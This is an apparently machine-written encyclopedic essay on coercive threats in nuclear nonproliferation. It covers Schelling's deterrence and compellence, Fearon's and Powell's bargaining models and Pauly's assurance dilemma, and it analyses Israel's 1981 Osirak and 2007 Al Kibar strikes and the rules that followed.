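# Credible threats of force in nonproliferation: strikes on nuclear and industrial facilities, arms-control bargaining, and the case of data centres

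## How a threat of force works in nonproliferation bargaining

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous weapon or technology from spreading to more states or groups. Governments pursue it mainly through treaties, inspections and export controls, and sometimes by threatening force. On 22 October 1962, after the discovery of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from the island against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. He said the United States would respond with full retaliation against the Soviet Union.

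### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy wanted Moscow not to fire its missiles and to remove them from Cuba. The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between these two kinds of demand in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a state from doing something it has not yet done, such as building a plant for bomb material. Compellence is a threat meant to make a state do something or stop something it has begun, such as operating a plant that is already running.

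Compellence is harder than deterrence, and Schelling's reasons apply almost unchanged to nuclear programmes. Someone who deters can draw a line and wait, preferably for ever, but someone who compels has to set a deadline. It must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. The demand is also vaguer, because telling a target to go back, unlike telling it to stop, leaves open how far it must go. For a nuclear programme, it might mean sealing a building, shipping fuel out of the country or ending all research. Often the only way to convince the target is to start hurting it and continue until it gives in, so the threatener needs a form of pressure that it can itself bear for that long.

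A nuclear programme can also cross a line gradually. Schelling gives the example of a child whose parents have forbidden him to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step plainly calls for punishment. Similarly, a state can buy a research reactor, learn to handle spent fuel and then build a small enrichment hall (enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that bombs need). By the time another government decides that the programme has crossed the line, that government's deterrent threat has failed and it needs to make a compellent one.

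Deterrent and compellent threats both include an assurance, which is a stated or implied promise not to attack a target that complies. "One more step and I shoot" won't stop someone who expects to be shot even if he stands still. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that the victim has to see the pain as contingent on his own behaviour. A deterrer demonstrates the assurance every day that the other side stays back and is not attacked. A target of compellence, however, has to trust that complying will not lead to further demands.

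Some threats of force come without a promise to hold back if the target complies. When asked at the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq what Washington wanted Iran to learn from the war, a senior Bush administration official replied, "Take a number." In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) gives this as a case of menace without assurance, since it was unclear what Iran could have done to avoid being attacked.

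A threat is credible when the target believes that the threatener will probably carry it out if the target does not comply. A bluff can therefore be highly credible, while a target may not believe a government that fully intends to act.

A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. Attacks on unfinished reactors and enrichment plants are almost by definition preventive.

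### Why a state may attack although a deal would cost less

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that foresee how it would end ought to do better by agreeing to roughly the same outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, models this with two states, A and B, that dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys value worth c_A to A and c_B to B. A can therefore expect p − c_A from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − c_B, so both prefer any division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B. If the odds are even and each side would lose 0.1, that means any share for A between 40 and 60 per cent. With a range that wide, the puzzle is why rational governments ever fail to agree.

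They may miss it because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. For weapons programmes, though, Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, matters more. A deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the terms once its power has grown, and no court or police force above states can enforce them.

Preemption is one version of the problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can convincingly promise not to. If A wins with probability p_f when it strikes first and p_s when it strikes second, no peaceful division is safe once p_f − p_s exceeds c_A + c_B. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of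 striking first, he does not find them arguing that someone would attack whatever the diplomats arranged.

He takes preventive war more seriously. Suppose that A can press a new demand in every period, for ever, and that A is growing stronger. Then B will attack at the outset if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war in the first period, and p₂ is its higher chance in every later period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value both states place today on a benefit of 1 that arrives one period later. B's cost of fighting, c_B, is measured in units of one period's prize. The condition comes from reasoning backwards from the later periods. Once A is strong, it will demand p₂ + c_B(1 − δ), the largest share that B would surrender rather than fight. Before then, the most A can offer B to avoid war is the whole prize for one period. B compares fighting now with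 receiving that prize for one period and whatever A leaves it in each period after.

Numbers make the trouble visible. Let δ be 0.9, so that the whole stream of present and future prizes is worth 10. Let A's chance of winning rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and let a war cost B 2. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to B. A permanent division with 70 per cent for B would be worth 7 to B and 3 to A, and since A can expect less than 2 from a war, both would take it gladly. But from the second period on A can insist on 70 per cent for itself, and it will. Even if B gets everything in the first period, its total comes to 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.7. So B attacks, and the two of them throw away a deal that both preferred. (In the printed condition, 0.25 is greater than 0.02.)

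B fights because, in Fearon's phrase, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". B does not expect A to attack it later, and neither side has misjudged anything or wants war for its own sake.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one mechanism underlies preventive war, preemptive war and quarrels over territory that itself confers power. Two states, 1 and 2, are dividing a stream of benefits, and state 1 is on the rise. Bargaining breaks down when

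δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what states 1 and 2 could each secure by fighting at time t, and M₁(t+1) is what state 1 could secure by fighting one period later. δ is again the discount factor. In Powell's notation, B is the present value of everything there is to divide, and no longer a state. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus the two states would save by staying at peace.

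When states are patient (δ close to 1), the condition for preventive war simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, preventive war occurs when the rise exceeds 25 percentage points, but no rise is large enough if war would destroy half.

This arithmetic seems to favour attacking nuclear programmes, because a finished bomb may shift power a great deal almost overnight, and an air raid on a few buildings may harm the attacker much less than a full war would. But both models assume that the winner of the fight settles the dispute for good, and for strikes on facilities that assumption probably matters more than any of the models' variables. A raid that sets a programme back three years secures only those three years, and the attacker may then face the same choice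 again with an angrier opponent.

In Fearon's account, a rising state may avoid attack by giving up or limiting the source of its new strength. Nonproliferation agreements use this option, since a government can close a plant and let inspectors check that it stays closed, even though it cannot easily cap its own economic growth.

Powell adds a motive for attack that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Maintaining the forces to deter a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that one attempt to remove the threat would cost less. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Fearon's and Powell's models imply a rising state should never start a war, because time is on its side, yet Germany and Japan did so in the Second World War. A government that threatens a state whose weapons programme is young therefore can't assume that state will wait until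 it is stronger before going to war.

### Not knowing how far a programme has got

So far we have assumed that B knows exactly how fast A is rising. Real programmes are secret, and they stall or advance suddenly in ways that their own managers do not foresee.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a shift in power as the result of a state's decision to invest in weapons. Arming costs the target k. The target's war payoff is w_T(0) without the new weapons and w_T(1) with them, and its opponent's payoff from a war before the weapons exist is w_D(0). The target's discounted gain from arming is δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)]. If this gain is no greater than k, arming isn't worth the money. If it is no greater than 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0), the value a war would destroy, stopping the programme isn't worth a war. A programme is dangerous when the gain exceeds both amounts. When the opponent can see such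 a programme clearly, the threat of a preventive attack is enough to deter it, because the target would pay for weapons and get a war. When the opponent has only a noisy signal, the target may try to complete the bomb before the opponent acts. The opponent knows this and may attack without proof, sometimes hitting a state that had no programme.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) presents a related model that follows a nuclear programme over time. Without a deal, the state monitoring the programme lets it continue and attacks only when the bomb seems close. Chance largely determines when the programme advances and when the other state finds out, so the bomb may arrive as a surprise, a false alarm may turn into a crisis, and some preventive wars are mistakes. The model also implies that delaying a programme, or monitoring it better, may encourage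 states to try for the bomb. One plausible reason is that a state confident that it will spot the last step can tolerate the earlier ones.

Bas and Coe find that a nonproliferation deal is possible only where costly conflict would follow without one. Deals should come early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, but it must offer the proliferating state more. A state that expects a generous late offer therefore has a perverse incentive to turn down an early one and keep building.

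How much a threat can achieve without an offer depends on the target's alternatives. Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, a game theorist's summary of his own model, argues that fear of preventive war can stop a state from building nuclear weapons without any concessions, but that a state that can credibly threaten to build them anyway must get something in return for stopping.

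### When a target complies

The state with the programme has its own sum to do. Suppose the programme is worth G to it if no strike comes, and a strike would leave it worse off by L. It believes with probability q that the strike will come if it carries on. Carrying on is then worth (1 − q)G − qL, and stopping is worth 0. The target complies when q is at least

G/(G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 30, that is 10/40, or 25 per cent. A target may therefore yield to a threat it thinks is probably empty, so the threatener has some room to bluff.

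The sum takes the assurance for granted. Suppose instead that the target expects the strike with probability s even if it stops. Stopping is now worth −sL, and the threshold becomes

(G + sL)/(G + L)

At s = 0.2 the threshold is 16/40, or 40 per cent, which is 15 percentage points higher than with a perfect assurance. A more severe threat lowers the threshold. If L triples to 90, it drops to 10 per cent with a perfect assurance and 28 per cent with a one-in-five chance of a broken promise. But no increase in L can bring the threshold below s, because a target that expects the same treatment whether or not it complies has no reason to give anything up.

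This model leaves out a good deal. The target has only two choices, though real governments make partial concessions, or comply in public and hide the rest. G and L are fixed, though a threat may make the bomb look more valuable to the target, and disarming may make a later attack both more likely and worse. A strike eliminates all of G, though in practice it may only delay the programme. The model also omits the loss of face in giving way, rewards, and the difference between a country's losses and its ruler's. Finally, it omits the threatener's decision. Whether the threatener would really strike depends on what it would lose by striking, including through retaliation, and a careful target would consider that before estimating q.

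### What makes a threat believable, and what that does to the assurance

Words alone do little to convince an opponent that a state will fight. In Fearon's model, if announcing a readiness to fight got a state better terms, every state would announce it, resolute or not, so the announcement would carry no information. On 18 July 1914, for example, the German foreign secretary dismissed Russian threats in advance, predicting "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A signal is informative only if a less resolute state would be unwilling to send it, often because sending it raises the risk of war.

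Pauly examines how the same costly signals affect the assurance. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more credible tend to make its promise of restraint less credible. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a target with G = 10 and L = 30 puts q at 30 per cent and trusts the assurance completely. Its threshold is 25 per cent, so it complies. The coercer then moves bombers within range. The target raises q to 45 per cent, but it also begins to suspect that the bombers will strike even if it complies, and puts s at 30 per cent. This raises the threshold to 47.5 per cent, which is above q, so the target defies the threat even though it finds it more credible than before.

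The most obvious source of credibility is the ability to carry out the threat. In Pauly's example, a mugger without a gun cannot credibly threaten to shoot. But a state strong enough to strike at will can also strike after the target has disarmed, when the target has less to hit back with. Pauly thinks the United States has trouble coercing weak countries because of its strength, and by the counts he cites, most American threats have failed.

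Committing to a threat in public makes it more credible because backing down would hurt the leader politically. Fearon lists this political damage at home among the usual ways to make an announcement credible, along with building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and stationing soldiers abroad. But the people a leader has rallied behind the threat may resist when the leader wants to drop it. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. A target that sees such a law learns that the leader it is bargaining with may be unable to lift sanctions as promised.

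Allies can also raise doubt about whether a threatening state will hold back once its target complies. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms for the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in the colony of New York. His Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder that the terms denied them, and they attacked the retreating column. The French had intended to honour the terms but lost control of the allies who had made their threat so formidable.

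Forces in place can make a commitment hard to escape. Schelling's favourite example is Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese mainland, where Chiang Kai-shek stationed many of his best troops. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, and the United States could hardly have abandoned them. Those troops could deter an attack by staying put, but forces meant to compel have to move towards the target, and a build-up meant to frighten looks very much like one meant to invade. Continued talks are little evidence of either intention. In 1941 Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States after it had decided on war. Schelling saw that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it faster. A state some months from a bomb could therefore rush to finish it.

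Using force can make a government's threats more credible but its promises of restraint less so. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, called for air strikes even after securing the crew's release, to show others who might take hostages that the United States would decide what risks they faced. Such a strike shows resolve, but it also gives the next target reason to doubt that returning hostages will help. A reputation for sparing those who comply is separate from a reputation for resolve, and Schelling thought that only a long record of kept promises could demonstrate such a compellent assurance in advance.

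A threat is easier to believe when the threatener would lose little by carrying it out, though this isn't necessary for a threat to be credible. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* reject the common idea that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener, and Schelling observes that pedestrians stop trucks by stepping out in front of them. The most direct effect of having little to lose is to weaken the assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies. The usual argument for trusting a coercer is that it loses something by punishing and, once the target has given in, gains nothing. That argument is strong when the punishment is an invasion, but much weaker when it is one night's raid by aircraft that the target cannot shoot down.

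Pauly finds that coercion can fail even when the coercer is sincere and in full control. If the same sanctions or bombers are used to enforce both a nuclear demand and a demand about human rights, giving way on the nuclear programme alone brings no relief. A concession may also reveal new facts. A state that admits to a secret plant to avoid punishment may be punished anyway, because the admission persuades its accuser that there are others.

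Pauly studies the programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and reports that concessions followed rises in the credibility of assurance more closely than rises in the credibility of the threat. The measure is rough. He grades each kind of credibility as low, medium or high, largely from what leaders said, and the Libyan record is thin. He also reports that Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003 under severe threat when nobody had tried to assure it, though the concession was partial. That fits the threshold sum, in which a large enough L can lead a target to concede despite a moderate s.

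Each remedy he proposes has a drawback for the coercer. The coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, but then it must decide publicly which demands matter less. It can exclude allies and legislators who want more from the bargaining, but it must answer to them afterwards. Or it can show the target how much it already knows, as an investigator does with a suspect, so that confessing gives away nothing new. But doing so reveals some of how it gathers intelligence, and gives a target inclined to cheat a good idea of what it can still hide.

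## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. People who favour striking nuclear programmes, or threatening to, rely heavily on the Iraqi raid as a precedent. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that confidence in limited strikes rests largely on that one case. But scholars still disagree about how the raid affected Iraq's programme. Israel also made no public demand that Iraq or Syria could have met.

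### The reactor and its safeguards

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France declined but agreed in 1975 to sell a research reactor instead, which the French called Osirak and the Iraqis Tammuz. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

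A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs neutrons. Osirak's core was to sit in a pool of ordinary water, a design that leaves few spare neutrons for making plutonium. To produce much of it, Iraq would have had to surround the core with extra uranium, then remove the irradiated uranium and separate out the plutonium chemically. Italy had sold Iraq "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians could do the separation.

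French technicians worked at the Iraqi reactor site and reported daily. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. They would probably have had cameras over the reactor pool by the time the reactor started, though Iraq and the agency had not yet settled the details.

The fuel was a separate worry because France had promised uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which can be used directly in a bomb. French engineers then developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to about 7 per cent, and France tried to supply that instead. Iraq refused, and in 1980 France shipped about 12 kilograms of the bomb-grade fuel, somewhat more than half of what one weapon needs. France had also secretly taken precautions. These included irradiating the fuel in advance, which makes it dangerous to handle and so harder to steal, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified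 documents (introduction reprinted as Shafaq News, *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, 2021). France told Washington about the precautions, but nobody has established whether it told Israel.

### Diplomacy, sabotage and an Iranian raid

Israel complained formally to France in 1977. That year it also asked Iran, then still ruled by the shah, about joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. On 5 April 1979, three days before the reactor core was due to leave France, unidentified men entered a plant near Toulon and attached explosives to the core. The explosion caused a two-year delay, according to Time's *Attack* (1981). Reiter attributes it to Israeli agents, and thinks they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme.

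Israel also kept trying diplomacy. On 17 July 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin called in the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, and asked the Carter administration to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq before it was too late. Lewis cabled Washington that Israel would probably act on its own, perhaps within six months. He met Begin again in December to urge restraint and told him that the United States was pressing France and Italy. He also tried to alert the incoming Reagan team, but the new administration lost or dismissed his reports, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*. Begin may have taken Washington's subsequent silence for consent.

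These conversations had most of the parts of a compellent threat: a demand, a rough deadline and a hint of force. But Begin held them with the friend of Iraq's supplier, and Iraq received no offer to be left alone if it gave up the reactor.

Iran attacked Iraq's reactor site before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, eight days into the Iran–Iraq war, Iranian F-4 Phantoms bombed the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad, where the reactor was under construction. The CIA reported the next day that the planes had hit only secondary buildings. It isn't clear how much Iran wanted to destroy the reactor. Fuhrmann describes pilots on their way home from another raid, whereas Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) describes a planned approach at low level. *Document Friday* also relays an Iranian story, unsupported by documents, that Tehran later gave Israel reconnaissance photographs of the site.

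The Iranian raid mattered more for its effect on the safeguards. Most of the French staff went home, and Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for some months, saying the site was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed with the fuel, and the inspectors later accounted for all of it. But anyone in Israel who doubted that inspections would hold up in a crisis now had an example.

### The strike and Resolution 487

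On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. All the aircraft returned. Begin said that Israel had to strike before the reactor went into operation, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radiation over Baghdad and no Israeli government would have taken that risk. An American physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982 disputed the danger. The raid also came three weeks before an Israeli election, which Begin's party won. The opposition leader, Shimon Peres, had opposed the raid beforehand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* (1990), and many observers suspected Begin of timing it to win votes.

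On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from any such attacks or threats in future. It also urged Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. Israel did not accept the safeguards, and Iraq received no money. In 2009, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative chronology, an Iraqi member of parliament was still using the redress clause to seek at least a billion dollars.

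The resolution carried no sanctions. The United States voted for it and held back a delivery of F-16s to Israel, but resumed deliveries within a few months. It also warned that it would reconsider its own participation in UN bodies if they expelled Israel. The penalties of 1981 probably do little to deter a state from bombing a reactor.

### The dispute over what the raid achieved

Defenders of the raid note that Saddam wanted a bomb, that Israel destroyed his reactor, and that he had no bomb when the United States went to war with him in 1991. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary in that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the job easier. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of the argument the most careful. Tamsett argued in 2004 that the loss of Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium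 to uranium enrichment, which was harder and which Iraq had not mastered by 1991.

The strength of this argument depends first on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Reiter collects estimates that differ by a factor of 25. A sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, but Iraq may not have been able to build one with so little.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kg |
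|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 (no uranium blanket) | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French government | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli government | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |

All of these figures hold only if nobody stopped the work. The CIA thought a blanket could raise output to 10 kilograms, but strongly doubted that Iraq could build one unnoticed. Reiter explains why the work would have been hard to hide. Enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool, in front of French staff. Each rod was about a metre long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. The reactor would also have used fuel faster than research could explain, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off.

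That argument is persuasive for the first few years. It is weaker for later years, because Iraq had agreed to admit French technicians only until 1989. The argument also assumes that a French government would have given up a valuable customer when necessary. Reiter answers that France did refuse to rebuild the reactor after 1981, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources. In her account, Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists what they would need if they later acquired a better reactor outside safeguards. She writes that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. She therefore agrees with Tamsett about enrichment but concludes that the raid increased the long-term danger. Richard Betts, another political scientist,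 had predicted in September 1981 that the raid would make nuclear weapons more attractive across the Arab world, and in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) he argued that it may have accelerated Iraq's pursuit of them.

### The evidence from Iraqi sources

After the 2003 invasion, American forces captured millions of Iraqi state papers and tapes, some of which bear on what Saddam wanted before the raid. In 1978 he told officers that if the Arabs had "the atom", they could fight Israel with conventional armies because Israel would no longer dare to use its own nuclear weapons. In March 1979 he told senior party officials that Iraq should press its "Soviet friends" for a single weapon, to make possible a long war of attrition for the land lost in 1967. In *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki think these remarks make a stronger case for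 preventive action than Israeli officials made at the time.

The tapes show that Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid, partly for offensive purposes. But he hoped to get one from Moscow, so it is not clear that he expected his own laboratories to produce one soon. The tapes fit Braut-Hegghammer's account, in which Saddam strongly wanted a bomb but had no organised programme to build one.

According to former Iraqi scientists, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, in September 1981, after the strike. Jafar had been in prison since 1979. Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and eventually put him in charge of a secret weapons effort. The scientists also say that Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty by arguing that Iraq could learn to deceive the inspectors better from inside. Another scientist, Imad Khadduri,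 said in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* that he and his colleagues had been "so angry that we were ready to work on a military program".

According to the best-known figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter takes these from Jafar's memoir and from a 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, a defector with a poor reputation. Saddam's son-in-law, who also defected, called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him came to think that he exaggerated. The figures are also inconsistent. They imply a 17.5-fold increase in staff and a 25-fold increase in money, but Reiter elsewhere speaks of a 15-fold increase in both, and Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* puts the increase in commitment at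 tenfold. Because the figures are undated, we can't tell from them how much of the growth came soon after the raid. It seems safe to believe that the programme expanded greatly, but the size of the expansion is uncertain.

By August 1990 Iraq's larger programme had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and plans for 1,000. Jafar then expected to have enough material for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to build a weapon sooner from reactor fuel it already had, including the 12 kilograms France had shipped in 1980. Israel's bombs had destroyed the reactor but not the most directly usable bomb material in the country. When war came in 1991, Iraqi engineers had still not solved several weapon design problems, which Reiter argues would have delayed Iraq with or without Osirak.

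The Iraqi sources cannot settle whether Israel's raid caused Saddam's secret programme. Khadduri and Jafar have an interest in saying it did, since that would make Iraq's earlier nuclear work innocent. Saddam was also at war with Iran from September 1980, which would have been reason enough to want a bomb. Reiter concedes that Saddam might have built a secret programme even if Osirak had survived and inspections had worked, but thinks it would have come later. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA judged that the raid had dealt a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. That was reasonable two years after the raid, when the agency did not yet know about the enrichment work. Given what scholars know now, the claim that the raid denied Saddam a bomb before 1991 looks weak. The claim that it caused his secret programme is stronger, but it rests on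 witnesses' accounts and a counterfactual.

### Al Kibar

Syria's reactor was better suited to a weapons programme than Osirak. It stood at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, inside a plain cube-shaped building that foreign intelligence services had noticed around 2004. In March 2007 Israel obtained strong evidence that the building housed a reactor. American officials later described it as a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. Syria had not declared it to the IAEA, so nobody could argue, as people had about Osirak, that inspectors were monitoring it.

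Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the suspected reactor in Syria. In a memoir passage that Fuhrmann quotes, Bush wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed the target, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would bring "severe blowback". American intelligence analysts also had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. They had high confidence that the building held a reactor, but they had found no plant for separating plutonium. This doubt mattered a good deal because the United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist.

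Bush proposed something close to an ultimatum, in which the United States and its allies would expose the reactor, demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, and keep military force as an option. Olmert rejected the plan, and on 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed the building before Syria had loaded any fuel.

Israel said nothing after it bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007. It feared war with Syria, which had missiles and shared a border with Israel. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, lists that danger among the main risks of such strikes in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* (2018). Israeli planners thought President Bashar al-Assad would be less likely to retaliate if nobody forced him to admit what he had lost. Assad did not admit the loss, and Syria's complaint to the UN said only that Israeli aircraft had entered its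 airspace and dropped munitions. Syria reported no casualties or damage and did not ask the Security Council to meet. Workers razed the ruins and put up a new building. Weeks after the raid, Syria said that Israel had hit an unfinished military building. Few governments condemned the raid, and Israel did not officially acknowledge destroying a reactor until 2018.

The United States did not brief the public or the IAEA about the Syrian site until April 2008, when little was left to inspect. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, criticised Washington for withholding the information and Israel for striking before his inspectors could look. The inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June its board reported Syria to the Security Council,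 which took no action.

Nobody has shown that Syria tried to rebuild. That makes Al Kibar stronger evidence for preventive strikes than Osirak, but the two cases soon stop being comparable, because civil war broke out in Syria in 2011 and Islamic State later held the area. Syria also depended on a foreign supplier for nearly everything. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), suggests that states at this early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, while states that have mastered the whole fuel cycle may respond to an attack by speeding up their programmes. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) likewise finds that the strikes that delayed a programme came well before the state was close to a bomb.

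### Why Israel issued no ultimatum

An ultimatum would have made both raids harder to carry out. The aircraft that bombed Osirak had to cross Jordanian and Saudi airspace at low level to reach one building. Given a deadline, Iraq could have strengthened its air defences or rushed to start the reactor, and Begin himself said Israel would not have bombed it once it was running. Publicity would also have given France and the United States time to pressure Israel. In Syria, the plan for avoiding war depended on deniability, which a public demand would have removed. A government that can destroy what it objects to in one surprise attack has little need for the target's consent, and it may lose the chance to attack if it gives a warning.

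The two raids are poor precedents for threats because neither Saddam nor Assad received terms, so neither case shows whether he would have accepted them. At most, they faced an unspoken threat. In October 1981 Saddam explained to his advisers why he had expected the attack, according to the summary of a tape in Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981). If he did expect it beforehand, the unspoken threat failed to make him stop work on the reactor, but it also came with no assurance that stopping would prevent an attack.

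The raids may still have affected later threats in both of the ways that Pauly's assurance dilemma suggests. After Osirak, Begin announced that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it, and the raid made his statement easy to believe. But Israel had bombed Iraq even though Iraq was a treaty member with inspectors at the site, so other governments could conclude that accepting inspections would not protect them. Syria secretly built a reactor during the 26 years between the two raids, despite Begin's doctrine. Other states may have quietly decided against building one because of the same history, but those decisions would be hard to count.

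### The rules that followed

In 1981, international law gave research reactors little protection. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects nuclear power stations, with exceptions, but does not cover other nuclear facilities. So the states that objected to the raid turned to the IAEA. In September 1981 its General Conference, which includes all member states, condemned the attack and suspended technical assistance to Israel. A motion to suspend Israel from the agency failed a year later, after American objections.

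In resolutions of 1985 and 1990, the conference declared more generally that any armed attack on a nuclear facility devoted to peaceful purposes, or threat of one, violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute. The 1990 resolution adds that an attack or threat of attack on a safeguarded facility, whether operating or under construction, would require the Security Council to act immediately. A government that threatens to bomb a safeguarded plant to win a concession therefore goes against these resolutions even if it never attacks. The resolutions don't bind members, though, and governments have applied the principle unevenly. Iraq, which campaigned against Israel over Osirak, began bombing Iran's unfinished power reactors at Bushehr in March 1984 and met almost no condemnation.

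India and Pakistan did agree on a binding rule. Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and India had seen at Osirak what a surprise raid could do. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi considered destroying the plant in 1982 and again in 1984, in a joint operation with Israel, and approved a plan before calling it off at the last minute. Her son Rajiv took up the idea in 1986–87. Fear of international condemnation helped hold India back, as did the risk that Pakistan could retaliate in kind. Pakistani officials considered striking Indian nuclear installations during the 1984 crisis.

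Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, agreed informally in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. On 31 December 1988 Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, by then Pakistan's prime minister, oversaw the signing of a treaty to that effect. Each country promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, and not to help or encourage anyone else to do so, which would rule out a joint raid with Israel. The treaty covers enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as power stations, whether or not they are peaceful or under safeguards. It therefore covers Kahuta, which would have been hard to protect under the IAEA resolutions.

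India and Pakistan must give each other the latitude and longitude of their nuclear installations every January. Neither can check whether the other's list is complete, and their promise not to attack listed plants gives no practical protection to a secret one. But they have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including on 1 January 2002, when their armies were mobilised along the border after an attack on India's parliament.

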